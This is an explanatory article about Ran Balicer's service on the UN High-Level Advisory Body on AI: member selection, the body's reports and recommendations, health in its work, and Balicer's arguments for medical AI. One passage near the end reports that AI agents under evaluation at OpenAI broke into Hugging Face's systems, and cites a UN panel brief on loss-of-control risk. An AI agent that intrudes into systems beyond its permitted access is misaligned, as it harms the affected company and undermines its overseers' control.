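# Ran Balicer and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

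## Who Ran Balicer is and how the appointment came about

Ran Balicer is an Israeli public-health physician who heads innovation at Clalit Health Services, the country's largest health-care organisation. On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 people who had a year to work out how countries might govern AI together. The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The choice of members mattered because, although the body had little power of its own, its advice could decide the form of a future UN agency for AI, as Henshall (2023) pointed out in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* on the day of the launch.

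### Balicer's career

Balicer earned a medical degree at Tel Aviv University, then a master's in public health and a doctorate in health systems management at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. In 2010 he set up the Clalit Research Institute, which studies very large sets of patient records. He later became Clalit's chief innovation officer and deputy director-general.

Balicer's employer, Clalit, is a nonprofit health fund that both insures and treats its members. It has nearly five million members, slightly over half of all Israelis, according to The Jerusalem Post. Balicer told the newspaper in an interview that Clalit owns 14 medical centres and more than 1,500 community clinics and employs almost 35,000 people. Some of its electronic records go back to the early 1990s. An institute inside Clalit can build a prediction tool from members' records and give it to those members' doctors,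 as Clalit has done.

Outside Clalit, Balicer is a full professor at Ben-Gurion University and heads the health side of its national AI initiative, according to the university's *The Doctor of the Future Is Already Here*. From 2020 he chaired the team of experts that advised Israel's government and prime minister on COVID-19. His biography from HIMSS, an international association for health information technology, lists that post, his chairmanship of the Israeli Society for Quality in Healthcare since 2013, and advisory work for the World Health Organization (WHO). Such biographies usually come from their subjects, so the praise in them is less reliable, but the sources agree on the posts he has held. Calcalist's *AI will save the humane aspects of medicine, not replace it* (2026) still gives his title as chief innovation officer.

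Balicer served with Amandeep Singh Gill on Governing Health Futures 2030, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times*. According to the OECD's biography of Balicer, the commission aimed to find ways to use innovation to improve health, mainly among the young. Gill later became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and Gill's office ran the selection for the Advisory Body. DTH-Lab, a group that continues the commission's work, named both as former commissioners when it commented on the interim report.

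### From a proposal to a list of names

Guterres proposed the Advisory Body in 2020, three years before Balicer joined it, in a plan for UN work on technology called the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. It was to be "multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, academics and civil-society organisations would sit beside governments. The UN began to form it only in the summer of 2023. By then Guterres had said that he wanted an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy, and Gill called the Advisory Body the "first step" toward international governance (Tech Brew, 2023).

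On 9 August 2023 the UN emailed its contacts that nominations were open. Moreira (2023) forwarded the email to an internet rights mailing list in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*. Nominations closed at 11:59 pm Eastern time on 31 August, according to the copy of the call in eTrade for all's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. If the email marks the opening, candidates had a little over three weeks.

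Anyone could nominate themselves or someone else. In its call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN asked for "leading, relevant expertise" in fields that bear on the governance of AI "or domains of AI application". The second phrase left room for a physician, because deep knowledge of a field that uses AI was enough, even without a specialty in AI policy. The UN said it would judge nominees on their suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute, but it attached no weights or scores to these criteria. It said it would contact those under consideration directly.

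A second set of criteria applied to the group as a whole. The Advisory Body's terms of reference, which set its task and rules, are annexed to its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). They required a balance of gender, age, geography and expertise in the risks and applications of AI. Candidates were to come from Member States and the public call, and the Secretary-General would choose among them.

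Sources differ on how many people were considered for the seats. Gill told TIME on 30 August, a day before the deadline, that the public call had brought in more than 1,600 nominations and that he expected over 2,000 once governments had added theirs. The UN later gave the total as "over 2,000 nominations", but slides for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* list more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The lower figure most likely covers only the public call, though it may also count people rather than nominations, since two parties can nominate the same person. On either figure, about one candidate in fifty got a seat.

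Accounts also differ a little on who chose the members. Gill told TIME that the envoy's office would draw up a shortlist, with input from other UN organisations, and the Secretary-General would pick from it. A senior UN official who briefed reporters on 25 October said that the envoy's office had selected the group, with input from bodies such as UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Henshall reported that version. Both accounts could be true if Guterres largely accepted the office's shortlist. The UN has not published the length of the shortlist, which would show how much choice he had.

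The group also grew beyond its planned size. An early UN page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described a body of "up to 32 experts", and Gill gave TIME the same number. When Mozilla (2023) announced the appointment of its adviser Abeba Birhane on 26 October, it still wrote of "just 32 experts", but the list the UN released that day has 39 names. Under the terms of reference, these are 38 members and a "member Secretary", presumably Gill, whose office housed the secretariat. There is no public explanation for the extra seats.

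### The members and their critics

Guterres announced the names at a press conference in New York. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives a post and a country for nearly everyone, and a rough sort by post looks like this:

| Kind of post | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 15 | Wendy Hall (University of Southampton), Andreas Krause (ETH Zurich) |
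| Governments, parliaments and courts | 9 | Omar Al Olama (United Arab Emirates), Carme Artigas (Spain) |
| Foundations, civil-society groups and independent experts | 7 | Nighat Dad (Digital Rights Foundation), Jaan Tallinn (Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) |
| Companies | 6 | James Manyika (Google-Alphabet), Mira Murati (OpenAI) |
| Health-care providers | 1 | Ran Balicer (Clalit) |
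| United Nations | 1 | Amandeep Singh Gill |

Some members would fit in two categories, such as Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, who sits on Saudi Arabia's Shura Council and teaches computer science. The members came from 33 countries by the UN's count. Most countries had one member, while the United States had three. Balicer was the only member from Israel.

He was also the only member whose listed post, a senior one, was at a health-care provider. Nobody else was listed with a post at a hospital, health ministry or medical school. The list gives only one or two posts per person and leaves out training and earlier work, so other members may well have known a good deal about medicine.

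Reporters were more interested in the technology companies. Gizmodo's *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help It Figure Out How Risky AI* also noted that executives of OpenAI and Sony would sit on the panel. At the press conference, Guterres had warned that AI expertise sat "in a handful of companies and countries", and some of those companies now had a seat on the panel. The Associated Press reported his warning in a story that Euronews ran as *UN appoints panel to advise on international governance of AI* (2023).

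When someone asked the UN official about conflicts of interest at the briefing the day before, the official answered that "impartiality will come about organically" because members with different interests would sit at one table. That is reasonable when the interests collide, as those of a data-protection regulator and a software company often do. It works less well for an interest that several members share, such as the companies' wish for rules they can accept, and it does not replace asking members to declare their interests or step back from certain questions. Henshall mentions no such rule. However, company staff held six of the 39 seats, far too few to carry a decision alone, and a panel without them would have known less about the systems it was discussing.

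None of this coverage singled out Balicer, but the official's answer applies to him too. His employer, Clalit, builds its own machine-learning tools, and Balicer said at a 2026 conference that it had decided to open its data to Israeli start-ups, so Clalit has a stake in how governments regulate medical AI. There is no evidence that this stake affected his work at the UN.

### Who put Balicer forward

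It is not publicly known who nominated Balicer. Under the rules, the Israeli government, Clalit, a colleague or Balicer himself could have done so. The UN did not publish its reasons for choosing particular members.

An outsider can't tell from the published criteria why Guterres chose Balicer. Guterres had to balance the whole group, so each choice depended on the others. As a health executive from Israel, Balicer could have filled a gap in expertise, geography, or both, but he could equally have been chosen on general merit. He plainly met the published standard through his work at a research institute and his years of advising a government, but most people on a serious shortlist would have met it too.

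Balicer and Gill served on the same commission, so Gill, whose office drew up the shortlist, probably knew Balicer's work. This is not evidence that Gill recommended him, because people who work on digital health governance at this level tend to meet on the same panels. Other UN organisations also had a say in the shortlist, and Guterres made the final choice.

### The date of the appointment

Some encyclopedia entries date the appointment a month too early. Wikipedia's *Ran Balicer*, in a version from early 2025, says he joined the UN group "in September 2023" and cites a *Nature Medicine* article about AI in health care. But in the third week of September, Gill was still telling reporters at UN headquarters that his office planned to announce the group the following month, as Tech Brew reported on the 19th. The UN released the names on 26 October and counts the Advisory Body's twelve months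 from that day.

Balicer may have heard privately in September that he was under consideration, since the UN had promised to contact candidates directly. This is a guess, and being under consideration would not have made him a member. There is also a smaller discrepancy in the launch date, which the advisory body's slides give as 27 October because the members first met that day, by video.

### Service in a personal capacity

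Balicer served on the body in his personal capacity, not as a delegate of Israel or Clalit, although the UN list prints both names with his. The call for nominations, the terms of reference and the front page of the final report all state that members served in that capacity. The final report adds that members did not represent their organisations and that its wording implies no endorsement by those organisations. His membership therefore did not commit Clalit, where he was an executive, to anything.

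The terms of reference allow members to argue against their own governments' policies, but this independence is easier to believe in for some members than for others. Al Olama was a serving minister for AI, and it is hard to picture a minister opposing his own government. Balicer had looser ties to his government because he worked for a nonprofit health fund, although he had also spent three years advising Israel's government on the pandemic.

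After the Charité hospital in Berlin made Balicer an honorary professor in 2025, an official at the Israeli embassy in Germany said that his advice to the UN and the WHO "reinforces Israel's standing" in science and medicine, according to Ynetnews' *Germany's leading medical institution honors Israeli researcher*. Under the terms of reference, however, Balicer served on the UN body in a personal capacity and did not represent the Israeli state or his employer.

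## How the body worked and what its interim report proposed

The Advisory Body's members had 66 days from their appointment to write a first report, and they met the deadline of 31 December 2023. According to the UN, they then spent five months consulting people outside the group and less than three months writing the final report.

### The working arrangements

The terms of reference gave the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI two co-chairs and an executive committee with places for governments, companies, civil society and academia. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, from the Spanish government, and James Manyika of Google-Alphabet. A small secretariat in the technology envoy's office supported the body, and donors funded its work outside the UN's regular budget, according to the annexes to its interim report.

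The terms allowed the second report, due by 31 August 2024, to set out the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. But they also required the members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect UN structures along with "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". A strong regulator would have been hard to reconcile with these requirements.

The members divided their work among five working groups. One covered opportunities and "enablers", meaning the data, computing power and skills that a country needs to benefit from AI. The others covered risks and challenges, interoperability (whether different countries' rules can work together), alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. Ten themes applied to all five groups, including gender, human rights, open-source software and the future of work. The members left eight more subjects,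 including health, for the second phase, when they planned to consult outside experts in sessions called "deep dives".

The annexes to both reports name the groups but don't list their members, so they don't show which one Balicer joined. His profession doesn't indicate it either, since a physician would have fitted either the group on opportunities or the one on risks. He has no special title on either report's membership list. The lists mark only the co-chairs and, in the final report, two co-rapporteurs, Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake.

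### The "global governance deficit"

The central claim of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI was that the world had a "global governance deficit" in AI. Its members first argued that a few companies, in even fewer countries, developed AI and collected most of the rewards, while the harms fell unevenly. National laws also stop at the borders that AI systems cross. Governments and companies had already written many principles, often using the same words, such as fairness and transparency, but they had not agreed on how to apply them or whether to make them binding. So in many countries the developers and users of AI policed themselves. The members concluded that the world needed a common framework and that the UN, where every state has a seat, was the place to build it.

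The last step is the weakest, because universal membership lets the UN claim to speak for everyone but gives it no power over a company that trains its models in an uncooperative country. The members partly conceded this when they wrote that the UN "holds no panacea" and should not try to be the sole arbiter.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also did little to measure the deficit in its interim report. For the final report, it looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the 2023 declaration from the Bletchley summit on AI safety. Seven rich countries had joined all of them and 118 countries had joined none. This is good evidence that most governments had no part in writing the rules, but not that broader rules would work better. The members' reason for thinking they would is that companies and governments can still compete by lowering their standards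 if some countries stay outside.

### Five principles and seven functions

The interim report has five guiding principles for any new institution. AI governance should include and benefit everyone, serve the public interest, and develop alongside rules on data and shared public data sets. It should also be universal, with companies and civil society taking part, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Few governments would publicly object to most of this, but the public interest principle is more demanding because the members wrote under it that self-regulation was not enough and that states had to enforce binding norms.

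The seven functions are more specific. They are the jobs that somebody would have to do internationally, and the members ranked them by "institutional hardness", with scientific assessment at the soft end and compliance at the hard end. They also split the work into 15 subfunctions and estimated how long it would take to set up each one. Matching the subfunctions to the functions gives this picture:

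| Function, from softest to hardest | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|
| Assess regularly where AI is heading | 6–12 months |
| Make different countries' rules compatible | 6–24 months |
| Develop and harmonise standards for safety and risk | 12–24 months |
| Help countries develop and use AI | 12–24 months |
| Share talent, computing power and data | 12–24 months |
| Monitor risks, report incidents and respond to emergencies | More than 36 months |
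| Set norms and hold states and companies to them | From 24 to more than 36 months |

The "scientific assessment" subfunction is a public review of AI policies around the world at least every six months. The members thought it could be running within 6 to 12 months, which is plausible for something that needs experts and money but no new powers. They estimated 12 to 24 months for "standard setting", since national standards organisations have to reach a consensus. They estimated more than 36 months for "stabilization and response", an emergency capacity that includes "off-switches" for AI systems. States would presumably have to accept that somebody else could ask for a system to be shut down. The members did not explain how they reached these figures, which are best read as a rough order of difficulty.

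### Why the members put functions before institutions

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called its method "form follows function". Its members reviewed eleven existing organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They found features to borrow from several, but AI had too many uses and involved too many parties for them to copy any one exactly. They also compared nine current efforts to govern AI, including the EU's AI Act and China's interim measures, to see what was missing. They left the choice of institutions to the body's second phase.

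The terms of reference had asked for "a high-level analysis of options", but a government reading the interim report could not compare an agency with a looser network on price, powers or speed. Some of the organisations that commented wanted something firmer. In its summary of the feedback, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recorded requests for a new entity with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate.

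According to the final report, the harder functions, such as verification and enforcement, would first need treaty obligations, and nobody had yet made the case for them. This is right legally, since an international body can't enforce a duty that states have not accepted. It is less convincing on timing, because treaties take years and the members themselves warned that AI develops so fast that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late.

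### What a member's name on the report means

In an annex to the interim report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called the text "a majority consensus" and said it expected no member to endorse every point. The members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", probably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". The final report has nearly the same statement. Neither defines the majority or records who disagreed about what.

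Balicer's name on both reports therefore shows that he broadly agreed with them. He probably accepted their core, because the members reported wide agreement that a governance deficit existed and that the UN had a role in closing it. His name does not show whether he drafted, opposed or had no view on a particular sentence, such as one on autonomous weapons or training data. The same is true of the passages on health, even though he was the physician in the group.

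### The consultations and the final report

The second phase was much larger than the first. According to the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, it took in:

- 18 deep dives with more than 500 experts
- more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals
- a survey of 348 experts in 68 countries on the risks of AI, and another of around 120 experts on its opportunities
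- more than 40 meetings with governments, UN bodies and other groups
- over a hundred online discussions among the members, and three plenaries in person, in New York, Geneva and Singapore

The UN library's summary of the report gives slightly different figures for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, with more than 50 consultation sessions and over 2,000 participants. An annex to the report lists 47 meetings between January and May 2024, so the gap probably comes from what counts as a session.

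These numbers are a better measure of effort than of representativeness. For the risk survey, the envoy's office invited its own contacts and those of the members, then added people from regions with few respondents. About seven in ten respondents were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would grow substantially within 18 months. This result reflects the views of a well-connected group of specialists, half of them from Western countries.

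The consultations did change the proposals. Respondents largely confirmed the seven functions but asked for more on data, and the final report has a separate recommendation on it. The full list is:

1. An independent scientific panel on AI, to publish an annual report on capabilities and risks, quarterly digests and occasional papers on new problems.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, for governments and other interested parties.
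3. A standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards. Standards bodies had no agreed meaning even for "fairness" or "safety".
4. A network of training centres that would also lend out computing power and data.
5. A global fund for countries that can't pay for these things. None of the 100 most powerful computing clusters that could train large AI models was in a developing country.
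6. A framework for the data that developers use to train AI, covering its origin, use and exchange.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the rest.

An international AI agency is not on the list, although Guterres had wanted one and the terms of reference had raised it. Besides the lack of a case for enforcement powers, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI pointed to governments' reluctance to set up an expensive new organisation. The members also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. A nuclear programme needs particular materials, and states control much of the supply. Military AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may be neither costly to build nor difficult to hide.

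The body did not permanently rule out an agency. It wrote that states might reconsider if developers came close to building systems that nobody could control or contain, if systems appeared that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". Until then, the scientific panel could monitor for these developments.

### What the UN has set up since

Governments took up the first two recommendations. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that included a commitment to a scientific panel. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's website. The same decision set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets once a year, though the Advisory Body's members had asked for two meetings a year. The UN Secretary-General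 welcomed the dialogue in *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*. Lennon traces the idea of the panel to the Advisory Body in *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and they serve in a personal capacity, as Balicer did. Guterres chose the Advisory Body himself, but states had the final say over the panel, which gives it a stronger mandate and also exposes it more to politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says the panel's usefulness depends on whether it can balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

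On 1 July 2026 the panel released a preliminary report on seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The interim report had estimated 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment. The preliminary report met that estimate if counted from the General Assembly's decision, about ten months earlier, but it came two and a half years after the interim report.

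Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which could make it harder to hold those people accountable. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses.

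In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control. This conclusion comes close to the first condition under which the Advisory Body thought states might reconsider an agency.

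The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The Chinese business site 每经网, in *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), expected about 1,500 delegates on the opening day, but it may have been counting more narrowly. The agenda covered AI's opportunities and effects, gaps in countries' capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight.

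Human rights divided the participants in Geneva. Of the five principles, the one basing AI governance on the UN Charter and human rights law had drawn the strongest support in the Advisory Body's consultations. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law in their Geneva statements, but three legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! found that the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The scholars saw more hope of commitments on access to AI technology, a recurring theme. As of mid-October 2026, the next Dialogue was due in New York in May 2027.

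## What the body's reports and consultations said about health

Health comes up often in both of the Advisory Body's reports, usually for only a sentence or two. The members mostly used it as an example in arguments about AI in general, and none of their seven recommendations is specifically about medicine.

### Health in the interim report

Most of the hopeful examples are in one box near the front of the United Nations' *Interim Report* (2023). The members wrote that AI was broadening access to good care, for instance for mothers in sub-Saharan Africa, to support a wider claim that AI can bring services to people who have gone without them. But they named no country, programme or study, so a reader can't tell whether mothers became healthier or only gained another source of advice.

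In the same box they wrote that AI tools helped doctors detect various cancers and eye diseases sooner, "thereby saving lives". The claim, part of a case for AI in science, also has no source. Earlier detection saves lives only if treatment works better at that stage, and screening also finds growths that would never have done harm.

A few pages later, the members sorted the risks of AI by who might get hurt. Under "individuals" they listed diagnostics as a risk to physical and mental health, next to brain technology, but didn't explain what could go wrong. Elsewhere they warned that people may trust AI systems too much and lose their own skills over time. The members didn't connect these warnings to diagnostics, but both problems would make a faulty diagnostic tool more dangerous, since a doctor who has stopped checking its results won't catch its mistakes.

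The members also wanted countries to build "data commons", meaning shared public data sets, and named public health as one of the problems such data could help solve. This proposal was part of their argument that rules on AI and rules on data should develop together. Health records are a hard case because they are both very useful and very private. The members asked for arrangements that would protect personal data and make it easier to use, but did not say how to do both.

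In three other places, health care supplied a model for governing AI:

- **Gavi**, the alliance that helps poorer countries get vaccines, was a short-term example of how to share the benefits of a technology.
- **Generic medicines** were the comparison for public collections of AI models that anyone could adapt.
- **The WHO's disease surveillance** was one of two models for reporting AI incidents, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practices on nuclear safety.

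The comparison with generic medicines is the loosest of these. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient everywhere, while a diagnostic model trained on patients in one country may do worse in another. Each adapted model would need local testing, which takes money and staff that poorer health systems often lack.

### Missed uses

The members worried about "missed uses" of AI as well as its misuse. They defined missed uses in the United Nations interim report as failures to take advantage of AI, and to share its benefits, "out of an excess of caution". Their example was education. AI could raise concerns about pupils' privacy and teachers' control over their work, but hundreds of millions of students lack good learning materials, so not using AI may also do harm. The members wanted countries to weigh the risks of using AI against those of not using it. They added, under their principle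 on the public interest, that AI governance had to consider how missed uses affect economic and social development.

The idea of a missed use applies easily to medicine. A hospital that rejects a tool because it misses some tumours should also count the tumours its doctors miss without it. The members did not apply the idea this way, and a similar idea, "status quo risk", comes from Balicer's own articles. The comparison needs good evidence that the tool works, because otherwise any vendor could call a refusal to buy its product a missed use.

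In its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI kept the term "missed uses" but now attributed them to a lack of trust or to "missing enablers", such as gaps in capacity and ineffective governance. If caution is the problem, governments need to reconsider the trade-off, but a clinic without reliable electricity or trained staff needs investment. The second explanation fits poorer countries better and supports the members' proposals for a training network and a fund.

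### What the consultations added

The clearest public request on health came from the Digital Transformations for Health Lab (DTH-Lab), the successor to Balicer and Gill's old commission. It welcomed the interim report's attention to health and asked the members to make health one of the first sectors in which they applied their recommendations. It argued that most advice on governing AI treated it as a general-purpose technology without distinguishing between its uses, although the possible benefits and harms in health were especially large. A health group could be expected to ask for this, but its point about general advice is fair.

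DTH-Lab also wanted the principle of governing AI "in the public interest" replaced with one of maximising its "public value", which would mean weighing the benefits of each use against its risks and considering who benefits. It also wanted more attention paid to young people and to differences between social groups.

The final report kept the words "public interest" and did not make health a priority sector. It has a box on children, but this draws on a separate consultation about them, so DTH-Lab may not have influenced it.

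The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI held its deep dive on health on 22 May 2024, a week before its members met in Singapore. Health got one session, while peace and security got three, and agriculture and standards got two each. An annex to the body's final report lists 19 sessions, but the main text gives 18. ITU's *AI Governance Day* reports that co-chair Carme Artigas spoke of about 20.

The annex gives only the subject and date of the health session. There appears to be no public record of who chaired it, who took part or what they said. There is no evidence that Balicer led or attended the session, though he would have been an obvious person to involve. The final report lists health among the consultation topics and says that together they showed AI's "substantial potential" for development. This is too general to show what the health experts recommended or whether they disagreed.

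### The survey on risks

The envoy's office surveyed 348 experts for its AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024. It invited participants in the deep dives along with its other contacts. Of the respondents, 175 were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others group, a UN regional group that includes the United States and Israel, and 173 came from the rest of the world.

The respondents rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("very concerned"). One was inaccurate information or analysis from AI in critical fields, with misdiagnosis by medical AI given as the example. The average rating was 3.53 in the Western group and 3.88 among the others. This gap of only about a third of a point was the widest for any of the 14 harms. African respondents were the most worried, at 4.03. Overall, 58 per cent were concerned or very concerned, which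 placed this harm in the middle of the list, well below damage to the integrity of information, at 78 per cent.

Women were more worried than men about inaccurate output (3.97 against 3.50), but the two regional groups had almost the same proportion of women, so gender doesn't explain the gap between them. The published results don't give the reasons. Experts outside the West may expect imported tools to work less well on their patients, or may have less confidence in their regulators.

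These averages measure how worried respondents were that a harm would become more serious or widespread over the next 18 months, not how often wrong diagnoses occurred. The category also covers critical fields other than medicine, so a respondent thinking of errors in one of those fields would have raised the average just as much. The survey is fair evidence that these experts took the problem seriously, and that those outside the West took it somewhat more seriously.

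### Health in the final report

The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI has 16 boxes, on subjects such as children, national security and open AI systems. Several include material on health, but none is devoted to it. The members may have preferred to leave the subject to the WHO, since their terms ruled out duplicating existing work and the report lists three WHO documents on AI in health, though they did not give this as a reason.

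The members dropped the maternal-care and cancer examples and instead described research into early signs of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and AI's predictions of the structures of over 200 million proteins. More than two million scientists had used those predictions. The members were also more careful about evidence. They accepted that some claims about AI in science "might be hyped" and asked for experts in each field to assess AI's benefits rigorously. They warned that tools designed without enough knowledge of the field often work on a computer but not in practice, and they proposed training people in both public health and AI.

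The list of risks to individuals still includes medical diagnostics and now also includes access to health care. WHO disease surveillance is again a model for sharing information about AI incidents. The members said that if countries pooled data, researchers could, for example, combine disease records with weather records to study how climate change affects health.

One figure on health data looks doubtful. The members wrote that around half of the leading data sets in health care came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. Their footnote leads to the 2022 *Internet Health Report*, which is about the condition of the internet, not medicine. The figure probably describes AI data sets in general. Health data may well be just as concentrated, but this source is weak evidence of that.

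### Who expects to benefit

The envoy's office ran a second survey, the opportunity scan, from 9 to 21 August 2024. It invited more than 1,000 people and 121 replied. They were asked only about positive effects, and only those who said they knew about poorer countries answered the questions on them. Health and education were the development goals on which respondents expected AI to help most. The answers on health for the next three years were:

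| Expected effect of AI on health | High- and upper-middle-income countries (89 answers) | Lower-middle- and low-income countries (58 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| No positive effect | 11% | 29% |
| Minor positive effect | 34% | 36% |
| Positive effect | 34% | 31% |
| Major positive effect | 11% | 3% |
| Transformative positive effect | 10% | 0% |

In *What the AI report gets right—and what should alarm you* (2024), Bilal Mateen took these results as a warning that AI could widen the health gap between rich and poor countries. Mateen, the chief AI officer of the global health organisation PATH, was one of the experts surveyed. He wrote that 10 per cent of respondents expected a transformation in high-income countries and "not a single expert" expected one in poorer countries.

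Mateen gives the right numbers but presents them as views on the Sustainable Development Goals in general, when they match the answers on health alone. The 10 per cent is about nine people. The zero is the share of respondents who expected AI to have a transformative effect on health in poorer countries, but about seven in ten expected it to do at least some good there.

He also pointed out that 61 per cent of respondents thought AI had so far brought no benefit, or only a minor one, to health in poorer countries. For richer countries, the figure was still 45 per cent.

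### The dispute over a fund

Mateen agreed that AI in poorer countries needed dedicated money but doubted that a new, stand-alone fund was the best way to provide it. Health is one of the best-funded areas of development, he wrote, and even there donors were struggling to refill the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. A new fund would also have to choose between projects in fields it might not understand well. PATH had debated whether to spend money on AI for diagnosing tuberculosis, after some results suggested that it was not cost-effective. He suggested instead helping existing organisations such as the Global Fund to manage investments in AI.

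The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued for a new fund because it found no global fund with the size and mandate to meet poorer countries' needs for computing power, data, training and related work. It estimated those needs at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, for example, had paid for one project in its digital programme, worth $250,000. The body also argued that some needs are common to every field, and that sharing resources would get countries used to cooperating. It cited the Global Fund as a model for running the new fund, not as a channel for the money.

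The members' argument is strongest on computing power, which a hospital and a farming project could share. Mateen accepted this and suggested a compromise in which new financing would complement existing funds, while each field developed its own ability to govern AI. His argument is stronger on medical tools, because funders have to judge whether software does more for patients than the same money spent on drugs or nurses, and health funds already make such choices. But the Global Fund concentrates on three diseases, so it would be an awkward way to fund AI for maternal care or cancer detection, uses the members had praised in their interim report.

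## Balicer's public case for AI in health and the studies behind it

Balicer makes the case for medical AI in opinion articles and interviews. He does so most fully in *Responsible AI-driven healthcare*, which he wrote after chairing a health technology summit in Tel Aviv on 29 December 2025. Much of it praises the systems of Clalit, which he helps run, so his figures need checking against the studies they come from.

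### Two kinds of risk

Balicer begins with the risks of AI. Language models such as ChatGPT make things up, and some lawyers have paid fines for briefs that cited invented sources. In medicine, he is just as worried about bias. Doctors misdiagnose women with heart disease more often than men, and a system that learns from their records may repeat the mistake or make it worse. He adds that regulators are struggling to keep up.

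He then writes that a recurring theme in the Advisory Body's discussions was that careless adoption of AI and failure to adopt it are both dangerous, but people notice the second danger less. The body's reports made a similar point about "missed uses". Balicer uses the term "status quo risk" for the harm that continues when health systems don't introduce better tools. He says people seldom measure or discuss this harm, although patients already suffer from it.

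Balicer thinks public attitudes add to the problem because people forgive a doctor's mistake more readily than a machine's. He compares this to the resistance to driverless cars. But he doesn't discuss a good reason to be somewhat stricter with machines. A fault in widely used software can harm far more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it affects every clinic that runs the software.

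### What the OECD figures measure

As evidence for the size of status quo risk, Balicer cites *The Economics of Diagnostic Safety*, an OECD working paper by Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues (2025). He writes that roughly 15 per cent of diagnoses in developed countries are incorrect, delayed or inaccurate. He puts the cost of these "human errors" at about 17.5 per cent of health spending, or close to 1.8 per cent of GDP, and thinks the figures are probably too low.

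Slawomirski and colleagues wrote "up to 15%", depending on the setting, so Balicer has presented the top of a range as an average. The 1.8 per cent figure assumes a country that spends a tenth of its GDP on health. The OECD states that working papers do not represent its official views.

The 17.5 per cent combines the costs of wrong diagnoses, missed diagnoses and overdiagnosis, which means finding conditions that would never have harmed the patient. This matters for Balicer's argument because a more sensitive tool can reduce missed diagnoses while increasing overdiagnosis. Slawomirski and colleagues warned that new diagnostic technologies could raise the cost of errors if governments did not manage them. They also blamed fragmented care and missing information for diagnostic errors, so "human errors" is too narrow a label.

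They estimated that halving diagnostic errors could free up as much as 8 per cent of health spending, or $676 billion a year across the OECD. This is the value of fewer errors, however a health system achieves them. Their suggestions include peer review of diagnoses, fewer unnecessary tests and electronic records that alert doctors to results.

Balicer doesn't estimate how much of this harm AI could prevent. A large status quo risk only sets an upper limit on the benefit.

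### Supervising AI like a trainee

Balicer proposes treating AI like a colleague or trainee, with supervision, accountability and clear limits. He says Clalit focused from the start on machine learning that avoids the fabrications of text-generating models. Its platform, C-Pi, searches patients' records and suggests actions to their doctors. For example, if a blood test shows that a patient's kidney function has changed, it may recommend a different diabetes drug. In a 2026 CTech interview, *Prof. Ran Balicer*, he said that the doctor decides and the patient then gets a text message explaining that the doctor consulted an AI system.

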